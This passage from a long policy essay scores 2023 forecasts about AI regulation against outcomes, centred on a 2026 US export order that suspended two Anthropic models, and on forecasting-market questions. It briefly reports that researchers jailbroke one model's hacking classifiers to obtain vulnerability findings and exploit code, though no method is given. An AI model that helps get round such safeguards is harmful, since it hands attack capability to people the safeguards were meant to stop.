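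Other critics objected to the power the plan would give the state. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi (2026) quotes the writer Ramez Naam's view that the plan's proposals violate the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that the plan's monitoring, which includes taps on data-centre networks, would detect a country that cheated but would not prevent a government from abusing it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, members of the project answered that an American president could already seize control of an AI company or block its exports, and that the taps would let the public and other countries see what only Washington can see now.

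Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the two sides were really disagreeing about how soon superhuman AI would arrive. In Zvi's survey he says he would side with the plan's detractors if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and be closer to its supporters if he were sure superintelligence was coming in 2030. His explanation fits the argument about the drawbacks of controls, but it doesn't settle the technical question of whether controls on large data centres would be enough. The more efficient training becomes, the stronger the case for extending controls to smaller machines. Togelius and Plan A both accept this, but differ over whether it makes control intolerable from the start or only a problem for the 2030s.

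In a newer forecast, *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, the British security engineer Alec Muffett expects regulators to decide that individual access to "too much" computing power is a risk to society, and to justify this on grounds of public safety or child protection. In *Hobbyists running AI foundation models at home will be the next frontier*, he also predicts that people who run models at home will be the next target. These forecasts came too late to score alongside those of 2023, but they are easier to check than Togelius's because they don't depend on whether the regulation is effective.

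### The scores

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Jurisdiction and deadline | Probability | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | People start taking the danger seriously enough within six months | Worldwide, 29 September 2023 | 0.05 | Cannot be scored | None |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more | Worldwide, undated | None ("could") | Cannot be scored | None |
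| Friedberg, May 2023 | Regulators cannot track and approve which models run on which machines | Any, between May 2028 and May 2033 | 0.95 | Not yet due | None |
| *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, 2023 | If governments adopt the scheme, consumers never have to deal with it | Any, undated | 0.95 | Cannot be scored | None |
| 1a3orn, 2023 | A law bans links between more than a handful of H100s | United States, undated | None (story) | Cannot be scored | None |
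| Togelius, November 2023 | If AI safety regulation is effective, it regulates personal computing | Any, undated | 0.95 | Cannot be scored | None |
| Togelius, November 2023 | If a government regulates one AI method, researchers turn to others | Any, undated | 0.95 | Cannot be scored | None |

Nobody in the table earns a score, so the table does not show which side had better judgment about chips. Critics mostly described what strict control would involve, and Yudkowsky mostly described what he thought governments should do.

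Friedberg's forecast may also be impossible to score. If no regulator tries to track models on personal devices before 2033, nobody will know whether one could have.

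## The 2026 export order against closed models

After years of applying export law to chips, the American government applied it to AI models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both of which were closed. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

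### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

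Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

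Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person here means anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

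Officials said they had tried persuasion first. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said that Anthropic had refused to pause the release and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

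Anthropic objected that night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models on these grounds would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

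Anthropic had the stronger technical argument. It later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all of them wrote the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Commerce had offered no public evidence when it issued the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

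The two sides then met almost daily. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public until 1 July, the day after Commerce withdrew the whole order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests.

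According to DW, Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its strongest new models and to provide staff and computing power to help them.

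### Whether using a model is an export

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Lutnick cited two authorities for the Anthropic letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a BIS regulation, lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries.

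Neither the regulation nor the act fit the order well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. The act provides for review by other agencies and public notice before Commerce controls an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

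Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic had exported anything. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, this counts as an export to that person's home country, or a "deemed export". But a Fable user only sends questions and gets answers, and never sees the weights or source code. Calling this a release is a considerable stretch, according to *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

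Commerce could have argued that access is equivalent to release because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner as a deemed export.

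Rozenshtein considered a narrower theory, that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks, and a model might provide such information. This theory supports blocking dangerous answers better than it supports blocking all of them. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

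Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. In November, BIS restricted remote access to computing power by attaching the licence requirement to the chips, which are plainly exports.

### Closed services and published weights

The order worked because one American company ran the models on servers it controlled and could turn them off in an evening. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot turn off the copies other people run. The law also applies differently to closed and open-weight models.

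| What a government might restrict | Does export law cover it? | Would an order work? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that a company keeps secret | Yes, this is the clearest case | Yes, while the company can keep them from being stolen |
| Foreigners' use of a hosted model | Doubtful, since users get answers rather than the model | Yes, the company can cut them off |
| Weights that anyone can already download | Generally not | No, the copies are beyond recall |

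Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But an order covering only Anthropic's weights would not have affected ordinary users, since the weights never leave the company's servers. It would have affected foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Export regulations exempt widely disseminated software, so they no longer cover a model's weights once the developer publishes them. Even without that exemption, an order to the developer would not control copies that other people already have. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls can still work after the weights are published, but only "at the right chokepoints".

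Commerce could send the developer an "is informed" letter before publication, while the developer still has the only copy, but it might lose in court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export rules on encryption source code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A judge might not extend the same protection to weights, because people don't read them as they do source code.

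Foreign developers are harder to restrict. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai had almost certainly prepared the model before the order, but the order gave it good publicity. The four House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*, thought that open models were less than a year behind and that any ban would delay the problem only briefly. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months. Even a delay that short has some value, since the official who spoke to Axios wanted only a few weeks to harden the government's systems.

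### How it differed from the restrictions people expected in 2023

In 2023, critics expected government control to hurt open developers first. The order instead restricted Anthropic, a leading closed developer, but not open models. Howard had assumed that a developer who had to guarantee safety would keep the weights private and sell a narrow service. Anthropic was doing this with Fable 5, and the government could interrupt that service.

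The 2023 argument was also about new laws, with a new agency and perhaps a compute threshold. Lutnick instead used a 2018 act and did not mention training compute. He acted on a reported ability, which is closer to the test Altman preferred in his Senate testimony. Anderljung and colleagues wanted checks before release, but this order came three days after release. Commerce required a licence but published no criteria for getting one.

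In 2023, critics feared restrictions from an administration that believed in AI safety regulation, but the export order came under Trump, who had revoked Biden's reporting rule and abandoned the diffusion rule. Ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of up to 30 days and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Sacks had secured that language because he thought licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator, as critics had argued in 2023. In *Export controls*, Masnick (2026) complained that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering while Trump did it.

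The 2026 export order gave Anthropic an hour and a half to act, far less time than the delays discussed in the 2023 debate. Critics then worried that small companies would wait months for an agency's decision, and advocates worried that Congress would take years to create the agency.

None of the 2023 forecasts scored in the preceding sections anticipated an export order against a closed model. TIME's interviewee was right that executive agencies would act before Congress did, but the prediction was too vague to earn credit. The Technomancers article predicted that Europeans would lose API access to American models. They did lose access to two of them for 18 days, but because of the US order, so the article's claim about European law is still wrong. By late 2024, CEPA's *Curbing Code* had discussed possible export controls based on models' computing power. The next section covers a question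 on the forecasting site Metaculus about foreign access to AI services.

A sceptic who said in 2023 that the government "will not" force a leading laboratory to withdraw a model by the end of 2026 would have scored badly, with an implied probability of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.90.

### What critics and advocates can claim

Critics who feared arbitrary power have a strong case. One official used an unpublished letter to take a product away from people all over the world, citing a risk that covered only a few countries. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with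 comparable abilities. For four days in late June, the strongest version of the model was available only to organisations on a government list. Howard had warned about almost exactly this situation, in which a few approved users have the full model and the public does not.

The evidence that the government singled out Anthropic is mixed. The government treated OpenAI more gently, but it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which on 26 June went only to a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. Critics had also predicted that established companies would capture whoever regulated AI, but the order targeted Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion.

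Advocates can point out that the system did roughly what they wanted. Outside researchers found a weakness, the government heard about it within days, and a model that might have been dangerous was unavailable while its developer improved the safeguards. If Fable 5 had been an open model, nobody could have withdrawn it. The episode also supports Anderljung and colleagues' warning that people keep finding problems after release. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found a way through.

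This case holds only if the flaw was serious, and the tests on weaker models suggest that it wasn't. The process also differed from the one advocates had asked for. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if independent testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company repeated the point in its objection and asked for a process set out in statute. Three of the four House members who questioned Lutnick sponsored AI bills in July. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

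Alternatively, the order may vindicate neither side, because both were arguing about whether to create a power that the executive branch turned out to have, or was at least able to use for 18 days before Commerce withdrew the order. Developers faced a licence requirement even though a licensing law had been defeated. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to act only through private letters to individual companies. This reading explains the most, because it fits the order's haste and the poor match between the law and the facts without assuming that anyone acted in bad faith.

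The voluntary reviews have looked less voluntary since June, because a developer that declines one now knows what Commerce can do. By October, the administration had not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) was describing it as a "de facto" licensing system. Advocates would replace this system with a statute that has criteria and a right of appeal. Critics can reply that the statute would add a second licensing power, since Commerce could still issue export letters unless Congress took that power away.

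## Forecasting sites, base rates and warnings that change the outcome

Few essayists and podcasters in 2023 put numbers on their predictions, but users of forecasting websites did so every day. On Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. Both crowds mostly expected the American government to do nothing drastic, and they were mostly right. They also thought anything like the export order of June 2026 was very unlikely.

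### Licences, compute limits and a missed reporting rule

Metaculus' *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022) opened on 28 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, and asked whether anyone in Congress would introduce a bill before 2024 limiting the use of large language models. The 224 forecasters ended at 1%, and the question resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.0001. But forecasting just before a deadline is easy, and the wording probably also helped, because any single member can introduce a bill. Members introduced many AI bills in 2023, including one to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, but none counted as a limit on language models.

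Metaculus opened *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) on 17 May 2023, the day after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The question had a deadline at the end of 2025. The forecast was 10% in October 2024, with 43 forecasters, and 0.1% by November 2025. No such law appeared, so the two forecasts score 0.01 and 0.000001. Manifold's copy of the question, under the same title, was still at 21% in June 2025. Only 20 people had traded on it, and few players will tie up play money for six months to correct a little-watched price.

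These figures make the crowd look more accurate than it was, because licensing looked most likely in the summer of 2023, and by October 2024 forecasters already knew that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

Metaculus forecasters thought a US cap on computing power was unlikely in the near term but plausible by 2050. *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), which covered limits before 2026 on what a person or company may own, was at 0.1% in October 2025 and resolved No. A similar question, *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022), has stayed near 40%.

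The best numbers from 2023 itself come from a two-day workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, publisher of the pause letter. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, published the results on 16 May. About 20 people took part, some of them AI and policy specialists and some of them Metaculus's professional forecasters, but only five or six answered each question. According to Metaculus, the median forecasts were:

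- a 15% chance of limits on compute capacity by 2027
- a 7% chance that by 2028 the government would make chips carry firmware that tracks their use
- a 15% chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026
- a 5% chance that by 2027 the government would both restrict API access and forbid Americans to publish models above some level of power.

"API restrictions" meant a policy to prevent language models from accessing their own APIs, because that access might let AI agents built on them improve themselves. The June 2026 order would not count. Workshop participants put the chance of such restrictions at 7%, with or without a ban on strong open models, and the chance of both at 5%. They evidently thought that a government willing to impose the restrictions would probably ban strong open models as well.

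The 15% forecast for reporting requirements was wrong, and it scores 0.72 because Biden's executive order imposed them less than six months after the workshop. The event counts as having happened because the order itself created the duty, although Commerce never finished the regulation meant to implement it. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes that regulation. A stricter reading that required the finished regulation would give a score of 0.02. The participants underrated the mildest measure on their list, perhaps because they were thinking about Congress and the order needed no vote there.

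### The 1.9% forecast

Another question that opened on 17 May 2023 was whether the United States would restrict foreign access to some generative AI services before 2026. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) was 22% at the turn of 2024–25, with 48 forecasters, and 1.9% in October 2025, with 93. The deadline passed on 31 December 2025 without a restriction. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models and lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

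Late events count as not having happened, so the 1.9% forecast gets an almost perfect 0.0004. It would be unfair to forecasters to pretend that they had given 1.9% to an event in 2026, but it would be too generous to say that the order has no bearing on their judgment. A chance given for one period implies a chance for a longer one, if the risk per month stays the same:

chance over the longer period = 1 − (1 − p)^(longer period ÷ shorter period)

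In mid-October 2025 the question had about two and a half months left. If the risk stayed constant, a 1.9% chance for that period implies about a 6% chance of a restriction by 12 June 2026. The 22% forecast covered a year, and on the same assumption implies about 30% by that date. So the forecasters at the turn of 2024–25 came much closer to anticipating the order than those of October 2025, who had more information.

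The forecast fell from 22% to 1.9% partly because less time was left. With the monthly risk unchanged, it would have dropped to about 5% by mid-October. It dropped further because forecasters had cut the monthly risk by more than half. They had good reasons to. The Trump administration had abandoned the diffusion rule and was promoting American AI abroad, and Commerce had consistently held that using software over the internet was not an export, as Mayer Brown notes. A 6% event happens about one time in 17, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. But they seem to have assumed that an administration that liked exports would not suddenly stop them.

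Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a site run by the research organisation RAND, made a similar adjustment when asked whether the US government would introduce broad new export controls on AI between May and the end of 2025. The site's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the consensus fell from 55% in early May to 10% in December. It ended at 5%, and the government introduced no such controls, according to the site's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*.

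The wording of questions also affected who got credit. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?*, from June 2023, divided restrictions on AI services by scope. In January 2025, forecasters gave 35% to a ban on some entities and 7% to a ban on everyone outside the United States, with American or international licensing. By November 2025, the first figure had fallen to 4%. The June order came close to the option forecasters had thought unlikely, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that it was broader in one respect, since it also covered foreign nationals inside the country. Forecasters had been imagining something like the existing blacklists of Chinese companies.

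RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) is included only as context because it was written in November 2025. It ran until 31 July 2026, late enough to cover the order, but a control had to apply broadly, not just to one country or entity. Lutnick's letter went to a single company, so a person could have foreseen the order quite precisely and still have been right to answer No.

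Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026), written after the order, closes several of these gaps. It counts any new binding restriction by the end of the year on an American company's model other than Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including restrictions that the government later withdraws. Its 23 traders put the chance at 52%.

Disagreement over wording can make a question useless. Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, with a deadline at the end of 2025, was at 75% in December 2024. A few weeks later, the diffusion rule put export controls on the weights of closed models, though nobody enforced them. The rule also classed weights as technology, which export law treats separately from software. Manifold's copy of the question was at 80% in July 2025 and 4% by December. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the diffusion rule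 counts and 0.56 if it doesn't.

### Open models on the forecasting sites

On 14 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." The Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* could resolve Yes only if, by the end of 2025, open models filled the leaderboards, with the successors to GPT-4 and Claude far behind, or accounted for most business spending on running models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called for an end to large training runs, was the judge. The market had 403 traders and resolved No.

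Some traders complained about the test. The description said open models could win by being more cost-efficient, and one trader argued that the Chinese model Kimi K2 matched the best closed models at about a quarter of the price. Another thought the question was bound to resolve No even if the spirit of LeCun's claim came true. That may be so, but LeCun set a high bar himself by writing "unbeatable" and "Period". In 2025 open models had only 11% of business use in Menlo Ventures' survey, and a year later they were still about three months behind. LeCun's claim would have scored 0.90, but it is not in the table because it was about quality, not a restriction.

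Two other questions about much the same thing produced different answers. In *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked 126 Metaculus forecasters whether an open model would count as one of the leading models on that date. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026. Manifold's 2022 question, *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?*, covered output, use and prestige together. The people settling it first proposed 25%, based on traffic at OpenRouter, then 5% after a trader pointed out that the big closed companies barely use OpenRouter, and finally resolved it at the market price, 7%.

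The remaining questions about open models are only context, because they probably date from after 2023. Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* is about whether a new American law will regulate powerful open models more tightly than closed ones. Its forecast has swung widely, from 25% in October 2024, with ten forecasters, to 70% by August 2025 (Metaculus, 2025), 72% in an October 2025 listing, with 65 forecasters, and 33% by June 2026.

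The rise is hard to explain by events, since it happened while the White House was encouraging open weights and Congress was passing nothing on the subject. With so few participants, a handful of confident newcomers can move the forecast a long way. The 72% is weak evidence of a crowd's considered opinion, because the forecast nearly tripled in a year to reach it and then halved within another eight months. The question is not yet due, and a licensing bill like MONITOR might satisfy it.

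Manifold's market *By March 2026, will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight* was at 37% in October 2025, with 52 traders. To count, a politician had to call publicly for a ban on open-weight models in general. Support for a narrower rule, such as one for military contracts, was not enough. That condition excludes most of what Congress did in 2026, which focused on keeping Chinese models out of government. One trader had lowered his estimate because Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed and because he expected OpenAI's open model to have decent safety features, which would give politicians less to be alarmed about.

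### A prediction graded by its authors

In October 2023 the State of AI report predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments" over the next twelve months. The prediction is unhedged, so it counts as a probability of 0.95. *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) graded it Yes because the commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits remained voluntary and high-level. Its one-line explanation omits the strongest counterexample, the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024. That treaty had not come into force, though, and does not cover licences, weights or compute, so "limited progress" still seems fair. The score is 0.0025.

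The authors were more lenient elsewhere. They gave themselves five Yes grades, three No and two in between. Benaich (2023), in *State of AI Report 2023*, warns against "rounding a nearby event into a complete success". Yet they graded as Yes a prediction that a large AI company would buy or build a company making chips for running models, on the evidence that Altman was reportedly raising money for one.

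The day before publication, Perrigo listed a forecast that problems with enforcement and interpretation would keep the EU's AI Act from becoming a widely adopted model for other countries. It is missing from the ten predictions that Benaich and Chalmers graded a year later, so Benaich probably cut it at the last minute. Cutting a prediction is reasonable, but someone collecting predictions only from the scorecard would not know about this one.

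### What a 2023 forecaster could have taken from history

A forecaster can start with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and adjust for what is special about the case. Members of Congress have recently introduced around 15,000 bills every two years, and between about 270 and 370 of them, or roughly 2%, have become law. Some of those laws are minor, such as the ones that rename post offices. The 2% figure is slightly too low, because the text of a bill sometimes passes inside a bigger one.

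Two per cent was a good forecast for any particular AI bill in 2023, but it's too low for the claim that some licensing bill would pass, since there could be many. If Congress had considered 20, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one passing would have been 33%. The chances would not have been independent, because a Congress that rejects one licensing bill will probably reject the next. But licensing had support in both parties and from the head of OpenAI, which most bills lack. A forecast of about 5–10% by the end of 2026 would have been sensible, and would have scored 0.0025 to 0.01. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd ended at 1% for a condition that was easier to meet, any binding federal AI law before 2026.

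The European Commission's legislative proposals usually become law in some form, so the Technomancers author, who wrote "I suspect," could have been more confident that the AI Act would pass.

Laws also take time to have any effect:

| Law | Proposed | Enforceable | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | January 2012 | May 2018 | 6 years 4 months |
| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | February 2024 (in full) | 3 years 2 months |
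| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| UK Online Safety Act, child protection duties | May 2021 (draft bill) | July 2025 | 4 years 2 months |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal of intimate images | June 2024 | May 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

The table includes only laws that passed, so it leaves out failed proposals such as the many American privacy bills. Someone in 2023 who knew the history of European technology law would have guessed a delay of three to six years. For the Hawley–Blumenthal framework of September 2023, that would put licences between late 2026 and late 2029, if Congress had adopted it at all. The American laws in the table were faster, but they are narrower.

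Presidents can sign and cancel executive orders quickly. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the one on AI. Biden had signed 162 executive orders, so more than half survived that day. Whether an order survives depends mostly on whether the other party objects to it. Biden kept Trump's 2019 and 2020 orders on AI research and the government's use of AI, which hardly anyone disliked. The diffusion rule, a regulation rather than an order, lasted four months, and Manifold's question *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* resolved No in August 2025. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 had support in both parties and remain in force, with changes.

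In December 2023 Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order. A forecaster who gave him a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of keeping that promise would have put the chance of the order ending in January 2025 at 40%. Jeffries predicted that the order would end in court, and his wording implied a 95% probability. Courts do strike down executive orders, but a reporting requirement for a few companies was an unlikely target, and the next election was an obvious threat to the order.

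### Superforecasters and specialists

Base rates work badly when the subject is changing fast. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, its 169 participants were 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. They made their forecasts between June and October, just before ChatGPT appeared.

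According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the two groups disagreed about most things, and most of all about AI, where the superforecasters gave lower numbers. The superforecasters put about a 1% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. In January 2023, Samotsvety, another group of forecasters with an excellent record, put a 31% chance on AGI by 2030. The two forecasts defined AGI differently, but not differently enough to explain a 30-fold gap. According to the same analysis, there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects like AI or to events without precedent.

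The institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. This happened in July 2025, much sooner than either group expected. But the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups over all the short-term questions.

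Superforecasters' predictions about AI capabilities suffered because they expected things to go on much as before, while the technology improved every few months. The same expectation would have helped them predict AI policy, since the US Congress usually acts slowly. Policy can respond to capabilities, however. The government restricted Fable 5 because the new model seemed able to hack, not because a legislature had passed a bill. Someone who had underestimated how soon such a model would exist would also have underestimated the chance of an emergency order.

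The Metaculus workshop tried to allow for this. Participants gave a 10% chance to limits on training compute by 2025, but 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, meaning one that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of a major power. Splitting a forecast into conditions at least shows which part was wrong.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Critics whose predictions failed have a defence that base rates can't refute. They warned that SB 1047 and the EU AI Act would stifle open models. Newsom then vetoed the bill, and European negotiators eased the rules for open-source developers. On this view, the forecasts were right when the critics made them and turned out false only because people acted on the warnings.

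This can happen. Suppose a ban has a 70% chance if nobody raises the alarm, and the more likely people think the ban is, the harder they fight it:

chance of a ban = 0.70 − 0.50 × announced probability

If a critic announces a 70% chance of a ban and the warning lowers the real chance to 35%, the forecast is wrong because it was published. A forecast of 47% might be accurate, because announcing it would bring the chance to 47%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a number exists under fairly general conditions, so a forecaster who expects to influence events can allow for that influence. A critic who wants to stop a law still has a reason to exaggerate, since 70% is more frightening than 47%, but a scorer has no reason to excuse the exaggeration.

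For the defence to succeed, the critic's prediction should have been accurate about the proposal as it stood, and there should be evidence that the warning changed the decision, such as an amendment that addresses the objection or a statement by the person who decided. It helps if the critic said at the time that the outcome depended on public resistance.

SB 1047 meets part of this test. Lawyers with no obvious stake took the danger seriously, and Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) said the bill could significantly affect the publication of weights. Senator Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty after critics complained about it, which is direct evidence of their influence. The veto is less clear evidence. Newsom's published reason was that small models might be dangerous too, which is hardly a defence of open models. OpenAI and Meta had also opposed the bill, and he vetoes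 about one bill in six overall.

However, critics of SB 1047 don't really need the defence that their warnings changed the outcome, because they mostly argued about what the bill would do if it became law. The veto leaves those claims untested rather than false. One critic proposed a test on Manifold. The market *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models* would have counted a cluster of open models just below the bill's threshold as evidence that the bill amounted to a ban. This was a good idea because it made a vague fear checkable, and the critics of 2023 could have done the same.

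The defence that warnings changed the outcome is weaker in the European case. Parliament's draft would have put heavy duties on volunteers who published large models, as Keller showed, and the final Act did not. The defence would be plausible if Technomancers had predicted only that, but the claims that scored worst, about LoRA, GitHub and licences for API access, were wrong about the draft too, so warnings could not have removed those provisions. The pressure that changed the text came largely from people who had read it carefully, including GitHub and other open-source organisations, and from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect companies like Mistral.

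Bad proposals may also fade because officials come to understand the technology better. *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), a letter from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that lobbyists are most likely to push through harmful rules while a technology is new and poorly understood. Its author wanted Congress to suspend state AI laws to give regulators time to learn. If this argument is right, some 2023 proposals would have softened as officials learned more, regardless of who had warned against them.

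The larger problem is that anyone whose warning fails can claim that the warning prevented the outcome. Yudkowsky could claim this for every year in which AI does not kill everyone, and an advocate could say that the pause letter prevented an AI-designed plague by frightening laboratories into caution. Critics of regulation would not accept that without evidence, and they should provide evidence when they make the same claim about their own warnings. A forecast of what will happen "unless we stop it" is conditional, so it cannot be scored if people do stop it. An unconditional forecast keeps its score, with a note about any influence that can be shown, because otherwise the most vocal forecasters would be the hardest to prove wrong.

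### The scores

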